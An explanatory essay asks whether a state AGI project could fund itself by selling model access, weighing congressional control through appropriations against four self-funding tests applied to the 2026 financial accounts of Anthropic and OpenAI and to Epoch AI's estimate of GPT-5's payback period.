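# Could a state AGI project pay for itself by selling access to its models?

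## What it would mean for a state project to fund itself

In a state AGI project, a government would own or run the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. Private companies currently build the most capable models and earn money by selling access to them. The model stays on the company's computers, and customers pay a subscription or a fee based on how much text the model processes for them. A government with such a model could sell access too, or rent out its compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models. The project would be self-funding if this income covered its costs without new money from the legislature.

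No state has yet tried at scale to fund an AGI project by selling access to its models. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that he knew of no national government publicly running an AGI effort at the frontier. The evidence therefore has to come from companies' financial accounts.

### Voting the money as a means of control

Self-funding would also affect how much control a legislature has over a state AGI project, because legislatures control public bodies partly by voting their money. Most US federal agencies receive funds for one year at a time, so they must "regularly implore Congress" for more, as the Supreme Court put it in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America, Ltd* (2024). The bureau in that case is an exception. Congress set it up after the 2008 financial crisis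 and let it draw each year on the earnings of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, up to a cap of about $734 million in fiscal 2022. Trade associations for payday lenders argued that this arrangement was not an appropriation.

The Court disagreed, by seven votes to two. It held that an appropriation is a law that authorises spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. The Constitution does not require Congress to renew that law every year, although it limits funding for armies to two years, which might matter to a project inside the military. The first Congress had let the Post Office and the Customs Service fund themselves from the money they collected. So a law that let an AGI project keep its sales income and spend it on AI would probably stand. But the majority also wrote that Congress had "diminished this accountability" by giving the Bureau a standing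 source of funds, and a project with large sales would raise the same problem on a far larger scale.

Justice Alito's dissent traces the check to the English Crown's need for tax revenue. Medieval English kings lived on "ordinary" revenue from Crown lands, customs duties and feudal dues, and governed with little interference from Parliament. By the seventeenth century this revenue no longer covered the normal costs of government. James I and Charles I had to ask for taxes, and the House of Commons attached conditions. In 1628 it refused Charles money until he accepted the Petition of Right. By contrast, Sean Stiff (2020) notes in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, a Congressional Research Service report, that the French assembly, the Estates General, had granted French kings permanent revenue, and that they ruled from 1614 to 1789 without convening it.

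Congress would keep other tools. Sheffner (2021), in *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control*, explains that it can design an agency, set the terms on which its heads take and lose office, define its powers and reverse some of its actions by statute. But the most powerful of these tools typically require a new law, which both chambers must pass and the president can veto, whereas annual funding stops if even one chamber does nothing. A project with its own income would no longer face that threat. Kruly (2013) studied the few US agencies that fund themselves and judged them likely the most structurally independent in the federal government.

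Funding from a legislature doesn't guarantee oversight either. Congress paid for the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, but only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed. Bostrom points out that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president on Roosevelt's death.

A US agency also needs a statute before it may keep and spend the money it earns. Otherwise, the Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires it to pay any money it receives for the government into the Treasury, without deductions. Congress passed the first version of the Act in 1849, when customs agents were handing over only about 85% of the duties they collected and using the rest for expenses. Selling through a company does not avoid the rule. Stiff cites a case in which the Department of Energy transferred clean uranium to a company, which sold it to help pay for the department's decontamination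 work. Congress's auditors found in 2006 that the department had circumvented the Act by using the company as its sales agent. A state project that sold model access through a commercial partner could face the same objection.

Congress might therefore let a profitable project keep all its revenue, or still make it ask for every dollar it spent. The question here is whether the project would earn enough for that political choice to matter.

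### What a state project might look like

Americans are now discussing nationalisation. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp of the software company Palantir had been warning technology executives for months that it was coming. The published proposals differ widely on who would own the project and where its money would come from.

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that a US government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, on terms like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not think the project had to mean literal nationalisation. He wrote that "Congress will appropriate trillions for chips and power", and thought Congress would have to take part both because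 of the sums and to provide checks and balances. In his account, private companies make civilian sales after the dangerous period has passed, and those sales do not help pay for the project.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a more centralised version, a single project under direct government control. The government might establish it using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the supply of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. By taking up the necessary compute, the government could in effect ban large training runs elsewhere, though it is disputed whether this is feasible. One of the paper's seven safety features is a board of technical experts to which Congress would give binding authority over the training of new models. The board would act as a check on the project regardless of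 who funded it. None of the seven features concerns revenue.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes separating the two companies' research from their data centres after a takeover. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory under Congress. The data centres would operate like a water or power utility, charging users fees and balancing those fees against the need to raise capital. This is the proposal closest to a self-funding project, but only for the data centres. Another difficulty is that the state would step in only after investors had decided that the business did not pay.

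A government could instead own shares. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and place it in a public fund. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the fund's value at $7 trillion. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund would pay the Treasury 5% of that value each year, which would come to $350 billion, and could not use its money to bail out AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it did pass, the state would become a voting shareholder, but the companies would still have to fund development themselves. The $7 trillion is also a stock market valuation, which is a poor guide to what the companies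 earn in a year.

States can also jointly own a project that sells access to its models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a partnership between the United States, its allies and private firms, partly because a purely national project would concentrate power and could help someone undermine democracy. Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite communications network, is the better precedent for funding. Its member countries held shares, voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use, and received a financial return. By contrast, Bostrom expects that projects modelled on the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, would need massive government funding. Intelsat shows that states can own a profitable high-technology business, but whether AI development would be one depends on its costs.

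### How a seller of models earns and spends

Reports about AI companies mix several kinds of loss that differ greatly. For example, a hypothetical company that sells model access might have the following results for one year.

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Inference and other direct costs of serving customers | −40 |
| Left after serving customers | 60 |
| Development cost | −70 |
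| Sales staff, offices and administration | −5 |
| Operating loss | −15 |
| Accounting charge on notes convertible into shares | −30 |
| Net loss | −45 |

Inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, costs money for each request, which makes a model seller less like a software publisher. The gross margin is the share of revenue left after these direct costs, here 60%. The company has to use that money to pay for development, which includes research, experiments, training runs and the staff who do them. It isn't enough, so the company has an operating loss of 15, the gap between revenue and all running costs.

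The net loss is three times as large as the operating loss, but the company paid out no cash for the extra 30. It had borrowed through notes that lenders can convert into shares, and when the shares rose in value, accounting rules required it to record the increase as a charge. The operating loss is therefore a better guide to whether sales can pay for a project.

Even the operating loss leaves out most of the spending on construction. Suppose the company also spent 80 this year on a data centre for its next models. This is capital expenditure, money spent on a lasting asset, and accountants charge it over the asset's useful life. The new data centre opens next year, so it adds nothing to this year's loss. Of this year's running costs, 20 are charges for older data centres that the company paid for in earlier years. The company therefore took in 100 in cash, paid out 95 to run the business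 and 80 to build, and had to raise 75 from investors or lenders, although its operating loss was only 15.

Purchase commitments are even harder to see. If the company has signed a contract to lease compute for 60 a year over five years, beginning next January, it owes 300 whether or not its sales grow, and none of that appears in the table.

Revenue figures also need some care, because fast-growing companies often quote annualised revenue, which is a month's or a quarter's sales scaled up to a year. If the invented company's revenue was 100 for the year, with 12 of that in December, it could announce annualised revenue of 144.

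### Four tests of self-funding

"Paying for itself" could mean any of four things, each harder than the one before:

1. Sales cover the cost of serving customers.
2. Sales cover current development as well.
3. Sales cover the capital for the next generation of models as well.
4. Sales do all of this without state guarantees or purchases by public agencies.

The invented company passes the first test with 60 to spare. Passing it would help a state project, because each sale would reduce the amount the legislature had to approve. But a finance ministry would still not consider the project self-funding.

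The company falls 15 short on the second test, which compares this year's sales of finished models with spending on models that customers cannot yet buy. This comparison is reasonable even for a growing developer because, as Schneier and Sanders observe, models lose their value within months, when a newer one appears. A laboratory could pass the test immediately by stopping development, but it would have little to sell a year later.

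The company fails the third test by 75, the amount of cash it had to raise. Leasing can hide such a shortfall. A developer that rents all its compute has almost no capital expenditure, so it may appear to need no capital even when its purchase commitments are several times its revenue. The test should include those commitments. Borrowing only postpones the shortfall, because the company must repay the loan with interest from later sales.

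The fourth test excludes help that only a state can give. If the treasury guarantees a project's debts, lenders charge less because taxpayers carry the risk. Purchases by ministries are recorded as sales, but the legislature approved that money too. If 30 of the 100 in revenue came from ministries, only 70 would count.

How much control a legislature would lose depends on how many of these tests a project passes. A project that passed the second test but failed the third could run from day to day without a vote, but would need one whenever it wanted to build for a larger model, which is probably when legislators would most want a say. A project that passed the third would not need a vote even then, though the legislature could still put pressure on it by cutting what ministries spend on its models or by refusing to guarantee its debts. A project would be in the position of the French kings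 only if it also passed the fourth, and even then Congress could repeal the law that let it keep the money, if it had the votes.

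## Anthropic: sales that roughly cover current costs

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, earns its revenue by selling access to them, so its accounts are close to a test of whether a state project could pay for itself the same way. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, calls it the first company to list on the stock market that makes frontier models and has no other large business. Its accounts appear in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and in an amendment a week later that added the third quarter. Auditors have checked the annual figures but not yet those for 2026.

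According to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026), the company's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. About 79% of that came from customers who pay by use, and the rest from subscriptions. Usage is counted in tokens, which are small pieces of text. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens a customer sends and $20 per million the model produces, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor research firm Sacra.

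### Three quarters of 2026

The profile and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) also each give most of the quarterly figures below. The first-quarter costs are the half-year totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) minus the second-quarter costs. Some rows and columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

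| 2026, $ billion | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Nine months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| Other running costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 15.7 |
| All running costs | 6.4 | 10.6 | 17.5 | 34.5 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 | 1.77 |

The second test is whether sales cover current development. The operating result measures this because running costs include the research and training behind future models. Over nine months, Anthropic's sales fell short of its running costs by $1.3 billion, or about 4% of its revenue. It passed the test in the second quarter and narrowly failed in the third.

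Anthropic's sales have only very recently begun to roughly cover its current costs. In the first half of 2025, the company spent $2.3 billion on compute and took in $1.2 billion from customers. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) points out that the second quarter of 2026 was the only profitable quarter of the last seven. A finance ministry planning a state project would want a longer record.

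### Serving customers and building models

The compute bill covers both inference, which brings in money at once, and development, which brings in money later if at all.

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That is a gross margin of about 85%, which matches the figure in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion for research and development and describes all of it as computing costs. It can't all be compute, because the company's whole compute bill for the period was $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay as well.

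For every $100 that customers paid in the first half of the year, Anthropic spent about $15 on serving them, $60 on development and $30 on sales staff, administration and everything else. It easily passes the first test, covering the cost of serving customers. Development is its largest expense. Even if the whole $2.4 billion cost of serving customers was compute, about $6.5 billion of compute, nearly three quarters of the total, went to research, training and the company's own use.

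The margin has also improved quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on compute for development, with a gross margin of about 40%. It called the estimates somewhat speculative. But the prospectus also indicates improvement, since revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers was 2.35 times as high.

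It is hard to tell why. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) criticizes the company for not reporting how many tokens it sells or what each costs to produce. Serving may have become much cheaper, or customers may have moved to more expensive models. More than 40% of revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each of them. If it books some of those payments as a sales expense, its margin after paying the cloud companies is lower than 85%.

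None of this changes the result of the first test, because revenue exceeded the entire compute bill, including training, in all three quarters. It matters more for a state project that hopes to copy the margin, because the project would need to know whether the margin came from efficient computing, high prices or the way the accountants classified costs.

### What went wrong in the third quarter

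Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, but compute costs rose by $4.3 billion and other costs by $2.6 billion, so a profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme.

Anthropic needed the short-term compute because it typically signs contracts 12 to 18 months before it needs the capacity, and demand outgrew what it had ordered. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this way of buying to an airline leasing aircraft, which starts paying when the planes arrive, whether or not it fills the seats. On that schedule, Anthropic would have ordered its long-term capacity for the third quarter of 2026 during the first nine months of 2025, when its revenue totaled $2.5 billion. It had to fill the gap at short notice, and Rijo quotes the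 company as saying that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than the long-term kind. The company does not say how much more. If the difference were 50%, long-term contracts would have saved it about $1.7 billion, enough to turn the loss into a profit.

The donation charge is easier to disregard because Anthropic matches its employees' gifts to charity with its own shares, which uses no cash. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

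Anthropic's preferred measure also leaves out the shares it gives employees as pay. On that basis, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports a profit in both quarters, although the margin fell from 19% to 15%. This measure makes the business look like a better model for a state than it is, because staff accept shares partly in place of salary, and a government laboratory with no shares to offer would probably have to pay more in cash. The stock pay came to roughly $1 billion in the third quarter, so Anthropic still made money if stock pay is counted as a cost and the donations are left out.

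Price cuts did less damage but may last longer. New model versions and negotiated discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have caused this. Growth in usage more than made up for the reduction this time.

### The net loss of $104 billion

Anthropic's reported net loss for the first nine months of 2026, $104.0 billion or three times its revenue, is almost useless as evidence about the business. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) nevertheless took the losses as a sign that "profit is still elusive" for Anthropic and its rivals.

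Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts account for $94.3 billion of it. Like the charge in the invented company's accounts, this one used no cash. It was large because the shares rose so fast. A funding round in February valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and another in May valued it at $965 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the notes are in effect already converted.

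The remaining $9.7 billion includes the $1.3 billion operating loss and other items outside the running of the business, partly offset by $2.4 billion of interest on the company's savings. But operating cash flow, the money that came in from running the business minus the money that went out, was $6.6 billion over the nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

Up to $2.4 billion of that cash may be interest on investors' money, which a project with no investors would not earn. Subtracting all of it would still leave $4 billion, so the company would not be burning cash to operate.

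### What it has promised to spend

These figures exclude most of the compute Anthropic has agreed to buy or lease in later years. The amended prospectus puts these purchase commitments at $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. The suppliers include Google (about $121 billion), the chip company Broadcom ($161 billion of equipment leases), and the rocket company SpaceX.

Press reports in late October gave several other totals because they added up different parts of the first prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gave $441 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a range with $567 billion at the top, and Kahn reached $750 billion by adding chip leases. The November figure is broader because it covers both purchases and leases, including leases that have not started and deals signed after September.

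The payment dates matter more than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives enough detail to reconstruct them:

| Period | Due, $ billion | Average per year, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 69.8 | 70 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 377.7 | 116 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 447.9 | 30 |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion a year. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October. At that rate, the full commitments equal about eleven years of sales, and the part due within twelve months equals 87% of one year's sales.

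Suppose sales stopped growing at the October rate and the company bought only the compute it has already committed to buying. It would take in $80 billion over the year and pay $70 billion for compute. Its other costs, at the third quarter's pace and without the donations, would come to about $23 billion, leaving it about $12 billion short. Average sales 16% above the October rate would close the gap, which seems easy to achieve for a company whose revenue grew by 47% in a single quarter.

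Over the following three years, Anthropic's compute bill averages $116 billion a year. To keep earning between $1.72 and $2.08 for each dollar of compute, as it did in the last two quarters, it would need annual revenue of $200 billion to $240 billion, two and a half to three times the October rate. Its present sales would not cover the contracts it has signed, so it does not yet pass the third test, on capital for the next generation of models.

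Anthropic may not have to pay all of the $895.4 billion, because about $213.8 billion of it belongs to arrangements that the company can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. If all of that $213.8 billion were due between late 2027 and 2030, and Anthropic avoided paying any of it, its average annual bill in those years would drop to about $50 billion, which current sales could support. But it would then have much less compute for new models, and *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) found that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of revenue. Anthropic also expects to pay a further $150 billion to $175 billion, which the total leaves out, under contracts that set no fixed sum.

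By the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, about a fifth of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers within a year. Much of its revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while some of its compute contracts require payment even for unused capacity. The five largest customers supplied around a quarter of revenue over the nine months.

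Anthropic is trying to narrow this gap by offering discounts to customers who sign for several years with a minimum spend. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it is also leasing computing equipment itself instead of buying cloud services, while partners find the land, power and buildings. Anthropic expects this to replace costly short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. Strauss and O'Reilly warn that it also changes what the reported profits mean. The company used to record cloud services as an expense when the capacity became available, but accountants treat these leases more like investments in equipment. Anyone comparing the 2026 and 2027 operating results will have to allow for the change.

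### Who pays until the growth arrives

Anthropic also raises money from investors, including $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May. In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, which was expected to bring it about $79.4 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that existing holders were also selling some 24 million shares and would keep that money, so the whole sale was slightly larger. Seven business partners, including Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares. Oreskovic reports that the November total could reach $118 billion if the banks running the sale used their option on extra shares.

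Even without that option, investors agreed to provide about $200 billion in 2026, six times what customers paid in the first nine months of the year.

By Mowshowitz's count, the company raised $141 billion before the public share sale and still has $131 billion of it. The November money brings the total to roughly $237 billion, before subtracting fees and spending since September. Even without any sales revenue, that would cover three times the commitments due by September 2027, or about half of those due by the end of 2030.

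The reserve helps Anthropic sign contracts that its sales cannot yet support, because suppliers can see how Anthropic would pay them if its growth slowed. A state project would need similar backing, such as a reserve from the legislature or a treasury guarantee of its contracts. Either would make the project fail the fourth test, which rules out state guarantees and purchases by public agencies, even if the backing were never used.

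Anthropic cannot pass the fourth test either until it passes the third. Its backers are at least mostly private, but their support is hard to separate from its sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in the company, sell it compute, offer its models to their own customers and, as Forlini notes, buy those models for themselves. Some of the investors' money therefore returns to them as payment for compute, and some of Anthropic's revenue comes from its own investors. No single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue over the nine months, which limits how much any one of them could have raised the total.

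### Whether Anthropic is already profitable

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's sales plainly cover its current costs. He points to a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, dismisses the enormous net loss as an effect of the rising share price, and notes that the company has used very little of the money it raised. The full third-quarter accounts, which came out after he published, added an operating loss but also another $2.7 billion of incoming cash, so his argument survives. Developing new models cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion in six months, and it paid for almost all of that from sales, which is unusual for a young technology company.

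Kahn and Azhar look further ahead. Kahn stresses that Anthropic's payments to suppliers are fixed, while its customers are free to leave. Azhar accepts that Anthropic looks capable of reliable profits, but finds nothing in the prospectus that shows whether it can grow fast enough to pay for the compute it has ordered. Anthropic tells investors that it expects growth to slow, and says of its revenue, "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

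Mowshowitz is right about the past year, which is the period the second test measures. He also put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion and expected the company to need more. But Anthropic could cover its costs today and still be unable to pay for what it has ordered for 2029. Tripling sales by then would be slow by its standards, since Sacra puts its annualised revenue at only $9 billion at the end of 2025. It would still mean about $160 billion more in sales a year, in a market where prices are falling and a rival with a better model could take customers within months.

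Professional investors seem to regard the risk as real but bearable. Harrison Rolfes of the data firm PitchBook had estimated Anthropic's value at $1.42 trillion, according to MarketWatch. He thought it might fall to $1.27 trillion if compute spending before 2031 passed $600 billion and revenue failed to keep up. Anthropic has committed to spending $447.5 billion on compute in that period.

Shareholders can accept such a loss because they expect large gains if growth continues. If growth stopped, they would be the first to lose money, and Anthropic could try to renegotiate with its suppliers or sell more shares at a lower price. A state project with the same contracts would have to ask the legislature for more money just after its sales had fallen short of expectations.

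## OpenAI: large losses, and whether GPT-5 earned back its development

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sells the same kind of product as Anthropic, but its losses are larger than its revenue. Enough of its financial information has leaked to also examine whether a single model can earn back its development cost before a better one replaces it.

### The audited accounts for 2025

OpenAI has not published its accounts. In June 2026 the blogger Ed Zitron reported audited figures leaked to him, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. People familiar with the matter confirmed the figures to the Financial Times (*OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*).

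| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Per $100 of 2025 revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 100 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 57 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 147 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 44 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 12 |
| Operating loss | −8.78 | −20.92 | −160 |

OpenAI failed the second test, on current development. It spent $6.1 billion more on development than customers paid it, so it would have lost money even with no serving, marketing or administrative costs.

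OpenAI did better on the first test, covering the cost of serving customers, which accountants call "cost of revenue". Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* uses that cost to calculate a gross margin of 43%, up from 28% in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI's own adjusted figure for 2025 was lower, at 33%.

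The difference, about $1.3 billion, may come from the computing OpenAI provides to free ChatGPT users. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for Epoch AI, suspect that OpenAI counts this computing as marketing. The accounts give some evidence against this, because OpenAI paid Microsoft, its largest supplier, $17.2 billion in 2025 and recorded only $527 million of that as sales and marketing. But even if the entire marketing budget were a cost of serving users, sales would have fallen only $0.2 billion short of covering the total cost of serving them, so at worst OpenAI roughly broke even on the first test.

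The net loss attributable to OpenAI was $38.5 billion, much larger than the operating loss. As with Anthropic, most of the difference was a non-cash charge. OpenAI's charge was for the rising value of the convertible rights that investors held until OpenAI restructured in late 2025. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the charge was not expected to recur, but there was a similar charge of $12.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

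The same person said that OpenAI's loss was only $8 billion without non-cash items. This figure makes the business look better than it is, at least as a model for a government, because it leaves out shares given to staff, which Sevilla and colleagues put at $6 billion, and computing credits from Microsoft. Microsoft still had to provide the computing that the credits covered. A state project without such a partner or shares to hand out would have to find most of the $20.9 billion in cash.

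### The first nine months of 2026

The figures for 2026 come from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed its investors, and nobody has reported an audit of them. The Decoder reported the first-quarter figures in *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* and *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*. The Next Web reported the second-quarter operating loss in *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, and Dina (2026) reported the third-quarter figures in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

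| 2026, $ billion | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Nine months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 22.4 |
| Adjusted operating loss | −7.0 | −10.1 | −10.9 | −28.0 |
| Pay in shares | −2.3 | −2.2 | −2.6 | −7.1 |
| Operating loss | −9.3 | −12.3 | −13.5 | −35.1 |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | 1.63 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.57 |

November's headlines gave the adjusted loss of $10.9 billion. A Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), explains that this figure excludes pay in shares, which had risen to $2.6 billion. Including that pay gives the $13.5 billion loss in the table. The second-quarter figure for pay in shares is likewise the difference between the two reported losses.

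OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter, and its loss shrank relative to sales. Dina attributes the growth to new models, a push into AI agents and aggressive price cuts. But running costs, including share-based pay, rose by $4.5 billion, from about $19.0 billion to $23.5 billion, while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. Over the first nine months of the year, the company lost $1.57 for each dollar of sales, only slightly less than the $1.60 it lost in 2025.

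OpenAI uses up cash more slowly than it records losses. In the first quarter it had an operating loss of $9.3 billion but spent only $3.7 billion more cash than it took in. It held more than $73 billion in cash and securities, and had raised $122 billion from investors earlier in the year. This money lets the company keep operating while it fails the second test. OpenAI is much further from passing the third test, on capital for the next generation of models, because Obsolete puts the computing deals it struck in autumn 2025 at around $1.4 trillion.

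### How Epoch AI estimated what GPT-5 earned

The second test counts spending on future models against this year's sales. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that this makes a healthy business look unprofitable. They say each model earns enough to repay its own development, and the company loses money only because it is already building a bigger one. Suppose a model cost 5 to develop last year and earns 8 this year after serving costs, while the company spends 12 developing its successor. The model makes a profit of 3, but the company reports a loss of 4 for the year.

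Sevilla and colleagues tested this on GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. They published the study in January 2026 and revised it in March, after new information led them to raise their estimate of inference costs and lower their estimate of marketing costs. Epoch AI has commercial relationships with both companies, which did not review the work.

The study treats GPT-5 as OpenAI's leading model for 127 days, or about four months, until the company released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. GPT-5.2 seems to have been built on a different base. OpenAI reports revenue only for the whole company, so the study counts all of the company's sales in that period, including those from older models.

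OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. If revenue grew steadily between those points, it averaged close to $1.5 billion a month, or $6.1 billion for the whole period.

The study estimated inference costs from the reported 33% gross margin. On 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, that margin implies that running models cost about $8.8 billion that year. OpenAI earned $6.1 billion of the revenue during GPT-5's months, so the study assigned those months the same share of the cost, $4.1 billion. It then added $0.2 billion for servers and networking equipment. The total includes the cost of serving free users.

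Revenue of $6.1 billion minus direct costs of $4.3 billion leaves a gross profit of $1.8 billion (which the study rounds to $2 billion), or a gross margin of about 30%. When the researchers varied their assumptions, the margin stayed between 25% and 45% in nine cases out of ten.

Other running costs used up the rest. The study estimated about $1.2 billion for staff, $0.5 billion for sales and marketing and $0.2 billion for offices and administration. The researchers were least certain of the marketing figure. The staff figure is also uncertain because it assumes that 40% of employees' work went into running models and 60% into research, in line with how OpenAI divided its computing. On these numbers, OpenAI roughly broke even on running GPT-5, before any development cost. It also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue (about $1.2 billion) under an old agreement. The study leaves this payment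 out because the payment divides the proceeds between two companies and is little guide to what models cost to run.

Development was harder to pin down. The study put OpenAI's spending at about $15 billion for 2025:

| Development in 2025, Epoch AI's estimate | $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Compute | 8.3 |
| Staff | 4.6 |
| Data, including human experts | 1.0 |
| Other computing costs | 0.6 |
| Offices and administration | 0.4 |

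It then assumed that work on GPT-5 began on 16 April, when OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, o3, and that all the company's research spending from then until 7 August went into GPT-5. It took this to be 35% of the year's research spending, or about $5 billion.

Counting development costs from April to August is a convention, which leaves out some of GPT-5's costs and includes some that belong to other projects. OpenAI had been working towards GPT-5 for much longer, and earlier reasoning models probably helped. But some of the spending in those months went on other products, such as the video tool Sora, and some of what the researchers learned will be useful for later models.

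### Ten months to pay back, and four at the front

A model pays for itself if

monthly gross profit × months at the front ≥ development cost.

A model is "at the front" until a rival or a successor takes its customers. GPT-5 earned about $0.5 billion a month after inference costs. At that rate, it needed ten months at the front to recover its $5 billion development cost. It was there for four months and recovered about 40% of the cost.

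This version of the condition is lenient because it ignores the costs of staff, marketing and administration. If those are included, GPT-5 made no surplus and would never have paid back its development costs, however long it stayed ahead of competing models.

The audited accounts, which came out after the study, put OpenAI's development cost for 2025 at $19.18 billion, over $4 billion more than Epoch's estimate. Computing explains at least part of the difference, since OpenAI paid Microsoft alone $10.6 billion for research and development, while the study estimated $8.9 billion for all research computing. Applying the study's 35% share to the audited figure raises GPT-5's cost to $6.7 billion and the payback time to more than thirteen months.

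But the 35% looks too high. The period from 16 April to 7 August is 113 days, or 31% of a year. If spending grew steadily, as the study assumes, it was below its yearly average until the middle of July, so the share must be less than 31%. The study's growth rate of 2.3 times a year gives about 29%. On the audited total, that is $5.5 billion, so the corrections to the share and the total nearly cancel out.

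If the gross margin was 43%, as in the audited accounts, instead of 30%, GPT-5 would have earned a gross profit of about $0.65 billion a month, although the 43% margin may leave out some of the cost of computing for free users.

| Development cost of GPT-5 | Months to pay back at $0.5 billion a month | Months at $0.65 billion a month |
|---|---:|---:|
| $5.0 billion (Epoch's estimate) | 10.0 | 7.7 |
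| $6.7 billion (audited total, 35% share) | 13.4 | 10.3 |
| $5.5 billion (audited total, 29% share) | 11.0 | 8.5 |

GPT-5 would have needed nearly twice its four months even in the best of these cases.

Sevilla and colleagues also tried treating GPT-5.2 as a continuation of GPT-5, which extended the sales period by three months. Those months added about $2 billion of gross profit, for a total of around $4 billion by early March 2026. But two extra months of research for GPT-5.2 would have raised the development cost to more than $7 billion. The researchers thought the family might break even with another three months of sales. That estimate was generous, because they treated $7 billion as the minimum development cost.

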